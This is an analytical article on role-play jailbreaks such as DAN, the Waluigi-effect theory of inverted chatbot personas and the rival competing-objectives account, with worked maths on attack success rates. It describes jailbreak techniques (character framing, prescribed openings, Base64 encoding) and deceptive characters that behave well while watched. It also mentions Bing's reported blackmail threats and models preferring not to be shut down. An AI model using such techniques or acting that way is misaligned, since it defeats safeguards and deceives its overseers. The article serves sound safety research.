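# Role-play and persona jailbreaks as evidence about inverted chatbot personas

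## How a chatbot gets its default character, and what a role-play jailbreak is

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that, by giving a chatbot a character to play, gets it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Users discovered the method within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known early character, DAN, sounded so unlike ChatGPT's polite default that journalists called it an evil twin. That description would fit if teaching a model to be a helpful assistant also left an opposite character easy to elicit, but the prompts might succeed for more ordinary reasons.

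### From text prediction to the Assistant

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained only to continue text. The training text is vast, and much of it comes from the internet. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. The draws are usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

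Predicting text well takes a lot of information about speakers, even though nothing in this procedure refers to them. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, give an example in *The persona selection model* (2026). In a short story, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence has to fit what each of them knows and wants. Continuing a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum takes the same kind of information. A good base model can therefore write as many different people, and as fictional machines. A persona, in this sense, is any character whose manner and values the model's output follows. Science fiction has plenty of rogue computers that attack humans to protect themselves, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt is enough to make a model continue in that role.

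The model does not settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot doesn't fix an object at the start and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. They argue that personas work the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line narrows or shifts the range. A user who writes some of the lines can shift it a long way, on purpose or by accident.

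A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if a developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model write the assistant's lines. Developers then train it further. OpenAI (2022) described its procedure when it released ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote both sides of example conversations, and OpenAI trained an existing model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. The company repeated this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, several times.

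Training produces the Assistant, the default helpful character that a chatbot presents unless something in the conversation changes it. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, often with an apology or a reason, and the model generates it token by token like any other reply. Training makes refusals likely in certain situations but does not guarantee them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and it ran a separate filter to catch some of the unsafe content.

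*The persona selection model* offers one account of what this later training does. The base model's training leaves many assistants possible, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each later training example then makes the characters who would have given that reply more likely, and the others less so. A range of characters is still possible after training, and the conversation can still shift how likely each one is. Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it captures everything or that it will hold as the later stages of training grow. If the account is right, safety training makes hostile characters less likely without deleting them. The claim that it also makes them easier to reach needs a further argument.

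### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, add that people design such prompts deliberately to get around a model's safeguards. A role-play jailbreak assigns the model a character. Many other jailbreaks involve no character, and may translate the request into a language rare in the training text, put it into code, or attach an odd string of text found by automated search.

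Suppose a bookseller trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines to answer. The customer then asks it to write as a librarian who spoils every book she lends, and asks the librarian the same question. This time the chatbot names the murderer. It had the information both times, but the request for a character changed the text before the question, which changed the kind of answer that was likely to follow.

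Studies report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the study's grader counts as successful. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies instead count requests, and treat a request as a success if any one of several tries gets through. The rate then depends on how many tries each request gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p is 1%, 90 tries raise the chance to about 60%.

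Repeating a harmful request can produce a success even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When they asked once, a grader model using a written scoring guide marked none of the replies as successes. When they collected 100 replies to each request, the same grader marked at least one success for half of the requests, though some replies were incoherent or unrelated. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model with 50 replies per request, using a different set of 160 requests and a setting that makes replies more random. That figure is probably too high because some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, when a role-play prompt gets many tries, its success can be attributed to the character only if it succeeds more often than the plain request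 does in the same number of tries.

The choice of grader matters at least as much. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story with several characters. They ran it on 50 requests with each of three models, 150 cases in all. A check for refusal phrases counted 99 successes (66%), the grader with the scoring guide counted 56 (37%), and a classifier trained on human preferences counted none. The gap was wider for translation into rare languages, where the success rate was 96.0% by the phrase check and 2.7% by the scoring guide. Part of this gap comes from replies that merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies did this. Success rates from different studies therefore often cannot be compared, and a high rate alone is weak evidence that a character with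 harmful values was speaking.

### How DAN became an alter ego

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the prompt that made role-play jailbreaks famous. It appeared on Reddit in mid-December 2022, and a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker wrote it. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he took the idea from users who were getting ChatGPT to act as a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". His character was an AI with no rules to follow. As DAN, ChatGPT wrote that the CIA killed John F. Kennedy and that it wanted to become a real person.

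Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT would take on the name DAN but still decline certain questions, even when reminded to stay in character. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, added a pretend penalty for breaking character. Two more variants followed three days later, as Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported, and soon ChatGPT seemed to resist those too. Users assumed that OpenAI was blocking each version in turn, which is likely. The company declined to comment on DAN and had said only that it was updating the model every week.

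The pattern continued through 2023. Shen and colleagues gathered jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and elsewhere and tested them on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now succeeded less than 10% of the time, which they took as a sign of an unannounced safeguard. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Fixed prompts do much worse against recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a set of fixed disguises, including DAN-style role-play, worked in at most 0.2% of attempts on two of Anthropic's Claude models, while attacks that kept rewriting the request in response to the model's replies worked in roughly 5% to 9%.

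People spoke of an alter ego partly because of how the replies looked. A screenshot that Kotaku published shows ChatGPT answering a question about the date and time twice, once as itself, saying that it could not tell, and once as DAN, confidently giving both. Seeing the two answers side by side suggests two speakers, although one model wrote the whole reply. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) compared the pair to Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde. Anthropic has since used similar language, writing of models "adopting evil alter egos".

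Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that other users were building "evil" versions of ChatGPT but that his was meant to be neutral. Much of the coverage confused an AI without rules with an inverted persona, which has the Assistant's trained traits reversed. Some later versions of DAN produced openly hostile text. Getahun describes one case in which DAN said it would "endorse violence and discrimination", but a user had just asked it for something that would break OpenAI's guidelines.

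### Three claims about an opposite character

Talk of an evil twin can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim, the availability claim, is that the model can play a hostile character. One clear example is enough to establish it, and a successful role-play jailbreak can supply one. Shanahan and colleagues agree that jailbreaks show that a model trained on the whole range of human behaviour can produce disagreeable characters, but they think it is a mistake to see this as "an entity with its own agenda". A jailbreak only supports the availability claim if the reply itself is hostile. The librarian who gives away the ending is indiscreet, but she says nothing hostile.

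The stronger facilitation claim is that training the Assistant made its opposite easier to elicit than before. The Waluigi effect, the best-known theory of this kind, is the same claim about trained traits in general. To test it, researchers would give the same prompts to a model before and after the training and count how often the hostile character appears. They would also need to test other characters, such as pirates and librarians, as a control, because training that improves a model's ability to follow instructions may make every character easier to elicit. The claim is interesting only if the increase is larger for the Assistant's opposite than for the others.

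An ordinary jailbreak study has neither. It tests the finished chatbot and reports how often the prompt worked, and several rival explanations fit that result. The model may be able to play any character found in its training text, with the Assistant's opposite being just one of them. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes the problem to safety training. Either the model's tendency to follow instructions outweighs that training, or the model can handle kinds of input that the training never covered. None of these explanations requires that training the Assistant made its opposite easier to elicit.

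The persistence claim holds that the opposite character is a stable state, one that conversations fall into and do not leave. To test it, a researcher would have to follow long conversations and count the shifts from the Assistant to its opposite and back. A successful jailbreak may consist of a single reply, which doesn't show whether the character lasts. The early history of DAN, if anything, counts slightly against the claim. Users kept reminding ChatGPT to stay in character, and version 5.0 added a penalty because it kept slipping out. When Vice's reporters tried the role in February 2023, ChatGPT accepted it and then turned down two requests, saying each time that it would not or could not comply "even as DAN". This evidence is weak because it consists of anecdotes about one early chatbot, and DAN was at best a rough opposite of the Assistant.

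## The theory that training a good character creates its opposite

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) gave the facilitation claim its nickname and its best-known defence. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Nardo calls the character a developer wants a "luigi" and the character with the opposite traits a "waluigi", after a hero and his villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. The essay also contains a version of the persistence claim.

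### Why an opposite might come cheap

Nardo treats a language model as a weighted mixture of all the characters who could have produced the text so far:

P(next words | text) = Σᵢ P(characterᵢ | text) × P(next words | text, characterᵢ)

Each new line changes the weights roughly by Bayes' rule. A character's weight goes up if that character was likely to produce the line and down if not.

The running example is a dialogue in which Bob tells Alice that he hates croissants. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might believe Bob, or might suspect that he loves croissants and is hiding it from an oppressive authority. Both readings fit the dialogue, so both keep some probability. Nardo gives three reasons to expect that Bob secretly loves croissants, and regards them as three ways of stating the same explanation.

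Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants, for example, has probably had people talk about them. A model could learn that pattern and extend it to rules it hasn't seen before. This is plausible for a rule written into a prompt, but less so for training, where the model sees thousands of replies that keep the rule and few that break it. One of the essay's commenters suggested that early models followed the patterns of human stories because their training text held few conversations with AI assistants. Given enough transcripts of assistants that stay helpful, a model could learn not to expect a reversal in this kind of text.

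Stories also pair heroes with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, a kind couple who love dogs soon meet Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs and wants their fur, and a reader who knows the couple can partly predict what she is like. But the couple do not turn into Cruella. This trope would produce a hostile chatbot only if the model gave the antagonist's lines to the character who had been the hero. That happens only in the smaller set of stories where the hero was a villain all along or becomes one.

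The remaining argument is about description length. Nardo represents a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength, such as polite +0.8 or racist −0.7. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Specifying a complicated concept like politeness takes many bits, while specifying the plus or minus sign takes one.

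Suppose, using invented numbers, that a character has 20 traits, and that each takes 50 bits to specify plus 1 bit for its sign. Specifying either the luigi or the waluigi from scratch then takes 1,020 bits. Starting from the luigi, the instruction to reverse every sign might take only 5 bits, while specifying a pirate who differs from the luigi in ten traits would take about 510. On this view, once a developer has specified the luigi, specifying the waluigi takes little more information.

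However, a short description does not imply a high probability. The usual conversion from length to probability gives an object of length K a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so both characters start at 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. Training then provides evidence that separates them. If each training reply is twice as probable under the luigi as under the waluigi, 100 replies move the odds from even to 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the waluigi, though the two descriptions are still only 5 bits apart. Similarly, "Paris is not the capital of France" differs from the true sentence by one short word, but learning geography does not make a model more likely to write it.

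Nardo suspected that Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong measure and proposed "semiotic complexity", which depends on the model's own starting weights for characters. If that means the negative logarithm of a character's weight, then an opposite with low complexity is by definition a probable one, and the argument is circular. A commenter added that description length depends on the coding scheme. Counted in a model's tokens, the word that makes a character evil can take up a fifth or a third of a short description, which is not negligible.

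The argument does support a weaker claim, that once a model has a well-defined Assistant, a user can ask for its opposite in a few words by referring to it instead of describing a villain from scratch. Whether the model then plays the opposite character depends on how much weight that character still has after training. The same commenter thought Nardo had the overall effect backwards, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be nice, which made mean replies harder to get and therefore more remarkable.

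### Do conversations fall into the opposite?

Nardo conjectures that waluigis are attractors, which are states that a system moves toward and then stays in. Nardo argues that a single insult rules out a luigi for good, because a luigi never insults the user, while polite replies never rule out a waluigi, because it can imitate a luigi. Every turn carries some risk of an insult, and no later reply can bring the luigi back, so a long enough conversation should end with the waluigi.

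A mixture of two characters shows the flaw. Let the Assistant always be polite, and let its opposite misbehave on 5% of turns and imitate the Assistant on the rest. Give the opposite a starting weight of 1%. After n polite turns, Bayes' rule gives it a weight of

wₙ = (0.01 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.01 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.99)

Suppose a chatbot is a mixture of two characters, with a 99% chance of the Assistant, which never slips, and a 1% chance of its opposite, which slips on 5% of turns. Each polite turn is weak evidence against the opposite. After fifty of them, its probability falls to about 0.08%, and the risk of a slip on the next turn falls from 0.05% to about 0.004%. If the risk had stayed at 0.05%, a slip would be 39% likely within 1,000 turns and certain in the long run. In the mixture, the chance of a slip within n turns is 0.01 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which is 0.92% by turn 50 and never exceeds 1%. This is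 because drawing replies turn by turn from a true mixture is equivalent to picking one character at the start, with a 99% chance of the Assistant, and using it for every reply.

Commenters on the essay raised this objection with a simpler example of two characters who start at 50% each, and showed that the chance of ever seeing the bad character's distinctive behaviour levels off at 50%. Nardo agreed and called the original argument "sloppy". In a perfect Bayesian mixture the weights form a martingale, so the average of the possible future weights, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the present weight. In the example above, there is a 0.92% chance that the opposite's weight has risen to 100% by turn 50 and a 99.08% chance that it has fallen to 0.08%, which averages out to its starting weight of 1%.

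The conjecture therefore needs a further assumption, and Nardo and several commenters settled on limited memory. A model reads only a fixed amount of recent text, its context window. If the window holds 50 turns, older polite turns drop out of it, so the opposite's weight cannot fall below 0.08%, while a single insult still reduces the Assistant's weight to zero. An insult is then certain eventually, but with these numbers it takes about 26,000 turns on average. The opposite must also keep misbehaving after its first insult. Otherwise that insult drops out of the window too, and the Assistant comes back.

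Another possible assumption is that characters change, as they do in fiction. Suppose the Assistant turns hostile with a probability of 0.1% per turn. If the hostile character turns back with a probability of 0.01% per turn, the conversation will be hostile about 91% of the time in the long run. If that probability is 5% per turn, the share is about 2%. The result depends on how often hostile characters turn back. Some commenters thought that deceivers are unmasked in stories far more often than villains are redeemed, while others listed redeemed villains and double agents. Nardo replied that a double agent is still a deceiver and will still give out forbidden information. The conjecture would also hold if the opposite character had a high enough starting weight, but that needs separate evidence.

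Nardo withdrew the claim that the collapse is inevitable, because even a model with limited memory can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. In *The persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a similar failure in chatbots, which eventually produced text that looked like raw training data when users asked them to repeat a word many times. So the Assistant can break down without turning into its opposite.

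The evidence from real conversations was thin and mixed. Nardo cited Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, which in published transcripts turned rude and did not turn polite again. Commenters found that ChatGPT went back to its default after one forbidden answer unless the user kept pushing, and that Bing sometimes recovered too. Nardo asked one of them how anyone could tell that the polite reply came from a luigi and not from a waluigi in disguise. But if any polite reply could come from a disguised waluigi, no return to politeness could count against the conjecture. To test it, researchers have to define the hostile state by what the model does, or by measurements of persona drift inside the model.

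### What training from feedback leaves behind

Nardo argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove deceptive bad characters and may make the problem worse. The training lowers the probability of replies that people dislike, but a waluigi that knows people are watching gives replies they approve of, so their ratings never count against it.

The first half of this is sound within the mixture picture. An opposite that misbehaves in 5% of its replies will almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 rated replies, so training would remove it. Training would leave an opposite that misbehaves only after a cue that never comes up in training, because its replies there would give no reason to lower its weight relative to the Assistant.

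Training does not necessarily strengthen the hidden characters. One commenter asked what could raise their weight relative to the Assistant, given that both produce the same replies in training and earn the same scores. Another gave an example in which Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an open villain from the same games, each start with a weight of one third. If training removes Bowser, Luigi and Waluigi each rise to one half. Training has in a sense facilitated Waluigi, but Luigi has gained just as much, and the total weight of the hostile characters has fallen from two thirds to one half.

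Nardo cited as evidence experiments that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Larger models, and models with more training from feedback, more often gave worrying answers to test questions, such as that they would prefer not to be shut down. A commenter pointed out that other results in the same work went the way the developers intended: agreeableness and conscientiousness rose, and Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism fell. If training made the opposite character more prominent, one would expect at least some of these traits to move the other way. The questions also called for one-word answers, which reveal little about how a character develops over a conversation.

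In one reply, a commenter proposed a way in which training could build an opposite from scratch. Some quantity inside the network might always be positive in training and promote good behaviour when positive, so training would strengthen that link. If an odd input later made the quantity negative, the same link might promote bad behaviour, which training would never have had occasion to correct. The commenter had tested part of the idea on a small system that learned to balance a pole, and found that it became incompetent when an extra input took an unfamiliar value. Another commenter objected that an incompetent system has lost its goal, whereas a waluigi would skilfully pursue the opposite goal. The proposal is also close to mismatched generalization, the rival explanation in which safety training does not reach unusual inputs, and that explanation does not require a second character.

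### Jailbreaks as summoned characters

Nardo thinks the badly behaved character is in the mixture from the start, and that the user jailbreaks the model by writing the kind of scene in which such a character normally appears. Every line of the scene is then evidence for the waluigi. This differs from the common picture of a well-behaved character whom the user tricks or pressures into misbehaving, which Nardo considers a misunderstanding. In the two-character example, a single message that is 1,000 times as likely in a story about the opposite as in one about the Assistant would raise the probability of the opposite from 1% to about 91%. The martingale result does not prevent this, because it covers text that the model generates itself, and the user chose this text.

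To support this, Nardo designed a new role-play jailbreak and reported that it produced material OpenAI had tried hard to block. A commenter who tried the same approach got one forbidden answer and then a refusal. Nardo attributed the refusal to the commenter's second scene, which repeated a plot device in a way real fiction would not. That may be right, but an explanation made up after the fact is weak support. The jailbreak's success shows that a fictional frame can change what a model will write, but the result would be the same if the pull to continue the story outweighed safety training, which is the competing-objectives explanation.

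Nardo also called DAN the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT's training. One reader answered that DAN was ChatGPT with less filtering, still friendly and informative, and nothing like a murderous persona. The reader also said that a "rival" in fiction usually resembles the hero except in one key respect. If so, "opposite" is too strong a word, because a character that shares the Assistant's helpfulness but drops its caution differs from it in only one trait. A theory of full reversal predicts more differences than that.

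### Two attempts at a mathematical version

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture picture into theorems. They split a model's output into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. A second quantity, β, measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^β on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt can then make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part, and that the prompt need be no longer than

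(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences

where ε is how close to the bad part's behaviour one wants to get. The logarithm makes rarity a poor defence. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, a bad part with a weight of one in a million takes about 4 sentences to bring out, and one with a weight of one in a trillion takes about 7.

This theorem supports the availability claim for any behaviour that training leaves possible, and it doesn't single out the opposite of the Assistant. It also doesn't cover Nardo's hidden waluigi, because Wolf and colleagues require the bad part to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and a waluigi that imitates the Assistant for long stretches would break that condition. Their theorem about conversations conflicts with the attractor idea. The model's own good replies become part of the text and strengthen the good part, so a user who argues with the model over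 many turns has to supply more bad text than one who puts it all in a single prompt.

The facilitation claim depends on β. Wolf and colleagues tested a safety-trained version of Llama 2 on two behaviours, one concerning agreeableness and the other opposition to immigration. They could not extract the model's real bad part, so they used a copy they had trained to behave badly. With this stand-in, β was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for its base model. They conjecture that training from feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has more effect.

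Whether that makes the behaviour easier to elicit depends on both changes. When the bad part is rare, the prompt's length depends mainly on (ln 1/α)/β. If β rises fivefold, training must also raise ln 1/α fivefold to keep the required prompt from getting shorter. A bad part that starts at 10% would have to fall to 0.001%. If training reduced it by less than that, the facilitation claim would hold for that behaviour. But Wolf and colleagues also report that base models are easy to provoke into bad behaviour, which suggests that training made it harder to elicit overall. They leave the conjecture open. It is still the most precise form of Nardo's idea, because it depends on two quantities that researchers could measure before and after training.

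Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove something that sounds much closer to the Waluigi effect. They combine a model's hidden components by multiplication:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible output, the exponents βᵢ are weights that sum to one (unrelated to Wolf's β), and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also sum to one. Unlike in a mixture, where one character speaks at a time, every component influences every output, and two opposed components can cancel.

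The cancelling produces the effect. Suppose a luigi has weight 0.3, its exact opposite has 0.1, and a neutral component that treats all outputs alike has 0.6. Now raise the luigi to 0.4 but insist that the model's behaviour stay the same. The opposite has to rise to 0.2 to cancel the increase, and the neutral component drops to 0.4. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for small changes. If the luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's log-probabilities move by at most ε, the weight of a single opposed component W must rise by at least about

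(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

The vectors v_H and v_W record which outputs the luigi and W favour, and the denominator measures how strongly they conflict. The bound is positive only when ε is smaller than δ‖v_H‖.

Lee and colleagues state this result for a model with one opposed component, in which no aligned or neutral component loses weight. These conditions cannot all hold if read literally, because the weights sum to one and some component must lose weight when the luigi gains it. The result makes sense if the weight comes from a neutral component, as in the example, but if it comes from a component similar to the luigi, the opposite need not grow.

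More seriously, the theorem assumes that behaviour hardly changes. Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during later training. But the purpose of safety training is to change behaviour, and the bound disappears once the permitted change is large enough for the luigi's full gain to appear in the model's behaviour. In the example, the opposite grew only because the model had to behave exactly as before. Their second theorem shows that one can split any model into such components in infinitely many ways, so the weight of "the waluigi" depends on the split chosen. They say that the names are heuristic and need not match any persona inside a real model.

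Their framework predicts that, to first order, bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it should reduce bad outputs more than only strengthening the luigi, given the same limit on how much the model changes. Experiments can test this prediction.

### The ordinary role-play account

The role-play account by Shanahan and colleagues is simpler and explains much of the same evidence. They argue that the developer's description of the Assistant is short, and that the rest of the conversation can extend or override it. They cite Nardo's essay for the point that training text supplies many characters, but they don't single out the Assistant's opposite. They also write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model.

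This account fits Bing Chat's varied behavior in February 2023. According to Shanahan and colleagues, users reported that it threatened blackmail, declared love and expressed existential despair. A blackmailer may be the opposite of a helpful assistant, but a rejected lover is a stock character from another kind of story. However, Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on the base model, so they say little about how safety training changes the odds of each character.

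*The persona selection model* fills part of that gap by treating later training as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. It also allows for something like Nardo's twist. A model might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, like the hero of the television series *Breaking Bad*, even if the Assistant has no such plan at the start. On this account, that plot is one of many, and its likelihood depends on how common it is in text about assistants and how well the conversation fits it.

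Both this account and Nardo's assume that a trained chatbot still predicts text much as a base model does. Anthropic's researchers report in *The persona selection model* that this is not quite true. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the Assistant likes and a harmful one it dislikes. In one version, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The preference held across many variants, while the base model was typically close to even. The model was writing the user's words, so training had changed its predictions beyond the Assistant's lines. The change favoured what the Assistant prefers, which one would not expect if training had mainly strengthened a hidden opposite.

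The two theories differ most clearly on how safety training should affect the Assistant's opposite. On the ordinary account, training should make this character, like other harmful ones, less likely to appear, although a well-chosen prompt may still bring it out. If the Waluigi effect is real, training should make it easier to bring out.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the ordinary account's picture of how traits spread between characters. Researchers trained a model on 8,000 stories, half about one type of character and half about a rival type. Each type had its own arbitrary habit in response to a certain trigger, involving bees for one type and crows for the other. After training, the Assistant tended to show the habit of the type it resembled more. When standing instructions made the Assistant dismissive instead of helpful, its habit switched to match the dismissive characters. Similar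 tests used sarcastic characters and saboteurs, and the strength of the Assistant's preference varied with the rival type. A dismissive assistant is close to the reverse of a helpful one, yet both picked up their habits from stories about characters like them. The experiment did not compare how easily the dismissive character appeared before and after safety training, so it does not test the facilitation claim.

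## The theory that safety training is outweighed or does not reach

The main rival to the Waluigi effect is the theory in *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, that jailbreaks work because other training goals outweigh safety training or because safety training does not reach the prompt. This theory explains jailbreaks without a second character. Researchers still use its two categories. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for instance, sorts attacks by them.

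### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. In most conversations, one reply satisfies all three goals. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the failure that occurs when a prompt puts these goals in conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or writing very unlikely text.

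One attack of this kind tells the model how to begin its reply. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. If the prescribed opening sounds like agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people rarely agree to something and then decline it in the next sentence. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. The model follows the rules, starts to answer and continues, since a sudden reversal would be unlikely text.

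Wei and colleagues put DAN in this group. The prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the character, which draws on instruction following, and asks for replies that start with the character's name, which works like a prescribed opening. On this reading, the character is mostly a way to deliver instructions, so a friendly DAN should work about as well as a hostile one if the instructions are equally detailed.

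The other failure is mismatched generalization, in which a chatbot has skills that its safety training never covered. This can happen because a base model learns from a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training uses. The standard example is Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI's GPT-4 could read and follow requests in Base64, although its safety training probably contained few or none. It answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. The older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the code, so it was safe from the attack.

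Either explanation can account for a role-play jailbreak, and the chatbot's reply would look the same in both cases. Suppose the bookseller's chatbot learned to keep the novel's ending secret from thousands of conversations with customers, none of which involved writing stories. Asking it to write as an indiscreet librarian may then work because the training did not transfer to stories. If the training had included plenty of stories and the chatbot still named the murderer, the better explanation would be that the pull to stay in character outweighed the training.

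### The arithmetic of outweighing

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training procedure itself. They point out that the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of such an objective. For a prompt x and possible replies y, training looks for the distribution π that makes this quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts:

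E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over replies drawn from the trained model π. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

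The best possible π has a simple form:

π(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) × π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. If we call the distribution on the right π*, the objective can be written as β ln Z(x) − β × D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence D is never negative and equals zero only when π matches π*, so training can do no better than match π*.

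Each reply's new probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. *The persona selection model* gives a close account of later training, but the formula here applies to whole replies and does not involve characters.

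For the question of complying or refusing, only the odds matter, and Z cancels. If all compliant replies score alike and all refusals score alike, then

odds of complying after training = odds before training × e⁻ᵍ

where g is the scaled reward gap, the refusal's score minus the compliant reply's score, divided by β. The table below works through an illustrative case with invented numbers. A story context makes compliance a more natural continuation, and an unfamiliar format weakens the gap because training barely covered it.

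| Illustrative prompt | Odds before training | Scaled gap g | Chance of complying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 to 1 | 6 | 1% |
| Story context | 50 to 1 | 6 | 11% |
| Unfamiliar format | 4 to 1 | 2 | 35% |
| Story context in an unfamiliar format | 50 to 1 | 2 | 87% |

The story context corresponds to competing objectives, and the weakened gap corresponds to mismatched generalization. Each multiplies the odds of success, so two attacks that mostly fail alone can mostly succeed together. The same model with the same training goes from 1% to 87%, and the calculation includes no opposite character.

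Under the formula, training makes a reply more probable only if exp(r/β) exceeds Z, the reference model's average value of exp(r/β) for that prompt. Hostile replies that raters dislike fall below that level and become less probable. The facilitation claim, that training makes the Assistant's opposite easier to elicit, would therefore require training to shift the odds toward hostile replies on prompts it did not cover, which means g would have to be negative. If training simply has no effect on those prompts, g is close to zero and the odds are about what they were before training.

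Real training only approximates this optimum. The developer has usually already trained the reference model on example conversations, so it may refuse some requests before the reward model is used. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Stopping early also keeps the model near its starting point, so the general picture still holds, but the exact exponential may not.

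Wei and colleagues conclude that a conflict between safety and plausible text is inherent in this kind of training, and that larger models will not remove it. The formula supports only the weaker claim that any finite gap leaves some chance of compliance, and that chance shrinks very fast as the gap grows. With a gap of 12 instead of 6, the story context in the example would succeed 0.03% of the time. The side effects of such a large gap may be what limits a developer, because a model that learns to refuse so strongly may also start to refuse harmless requests.

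### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all current in spring 2023. They tried 30 types of prompt, including a control that left the request unchanged. The main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's. They then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 more requests, written by GPT-4, that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this larger set until they had collected the data.

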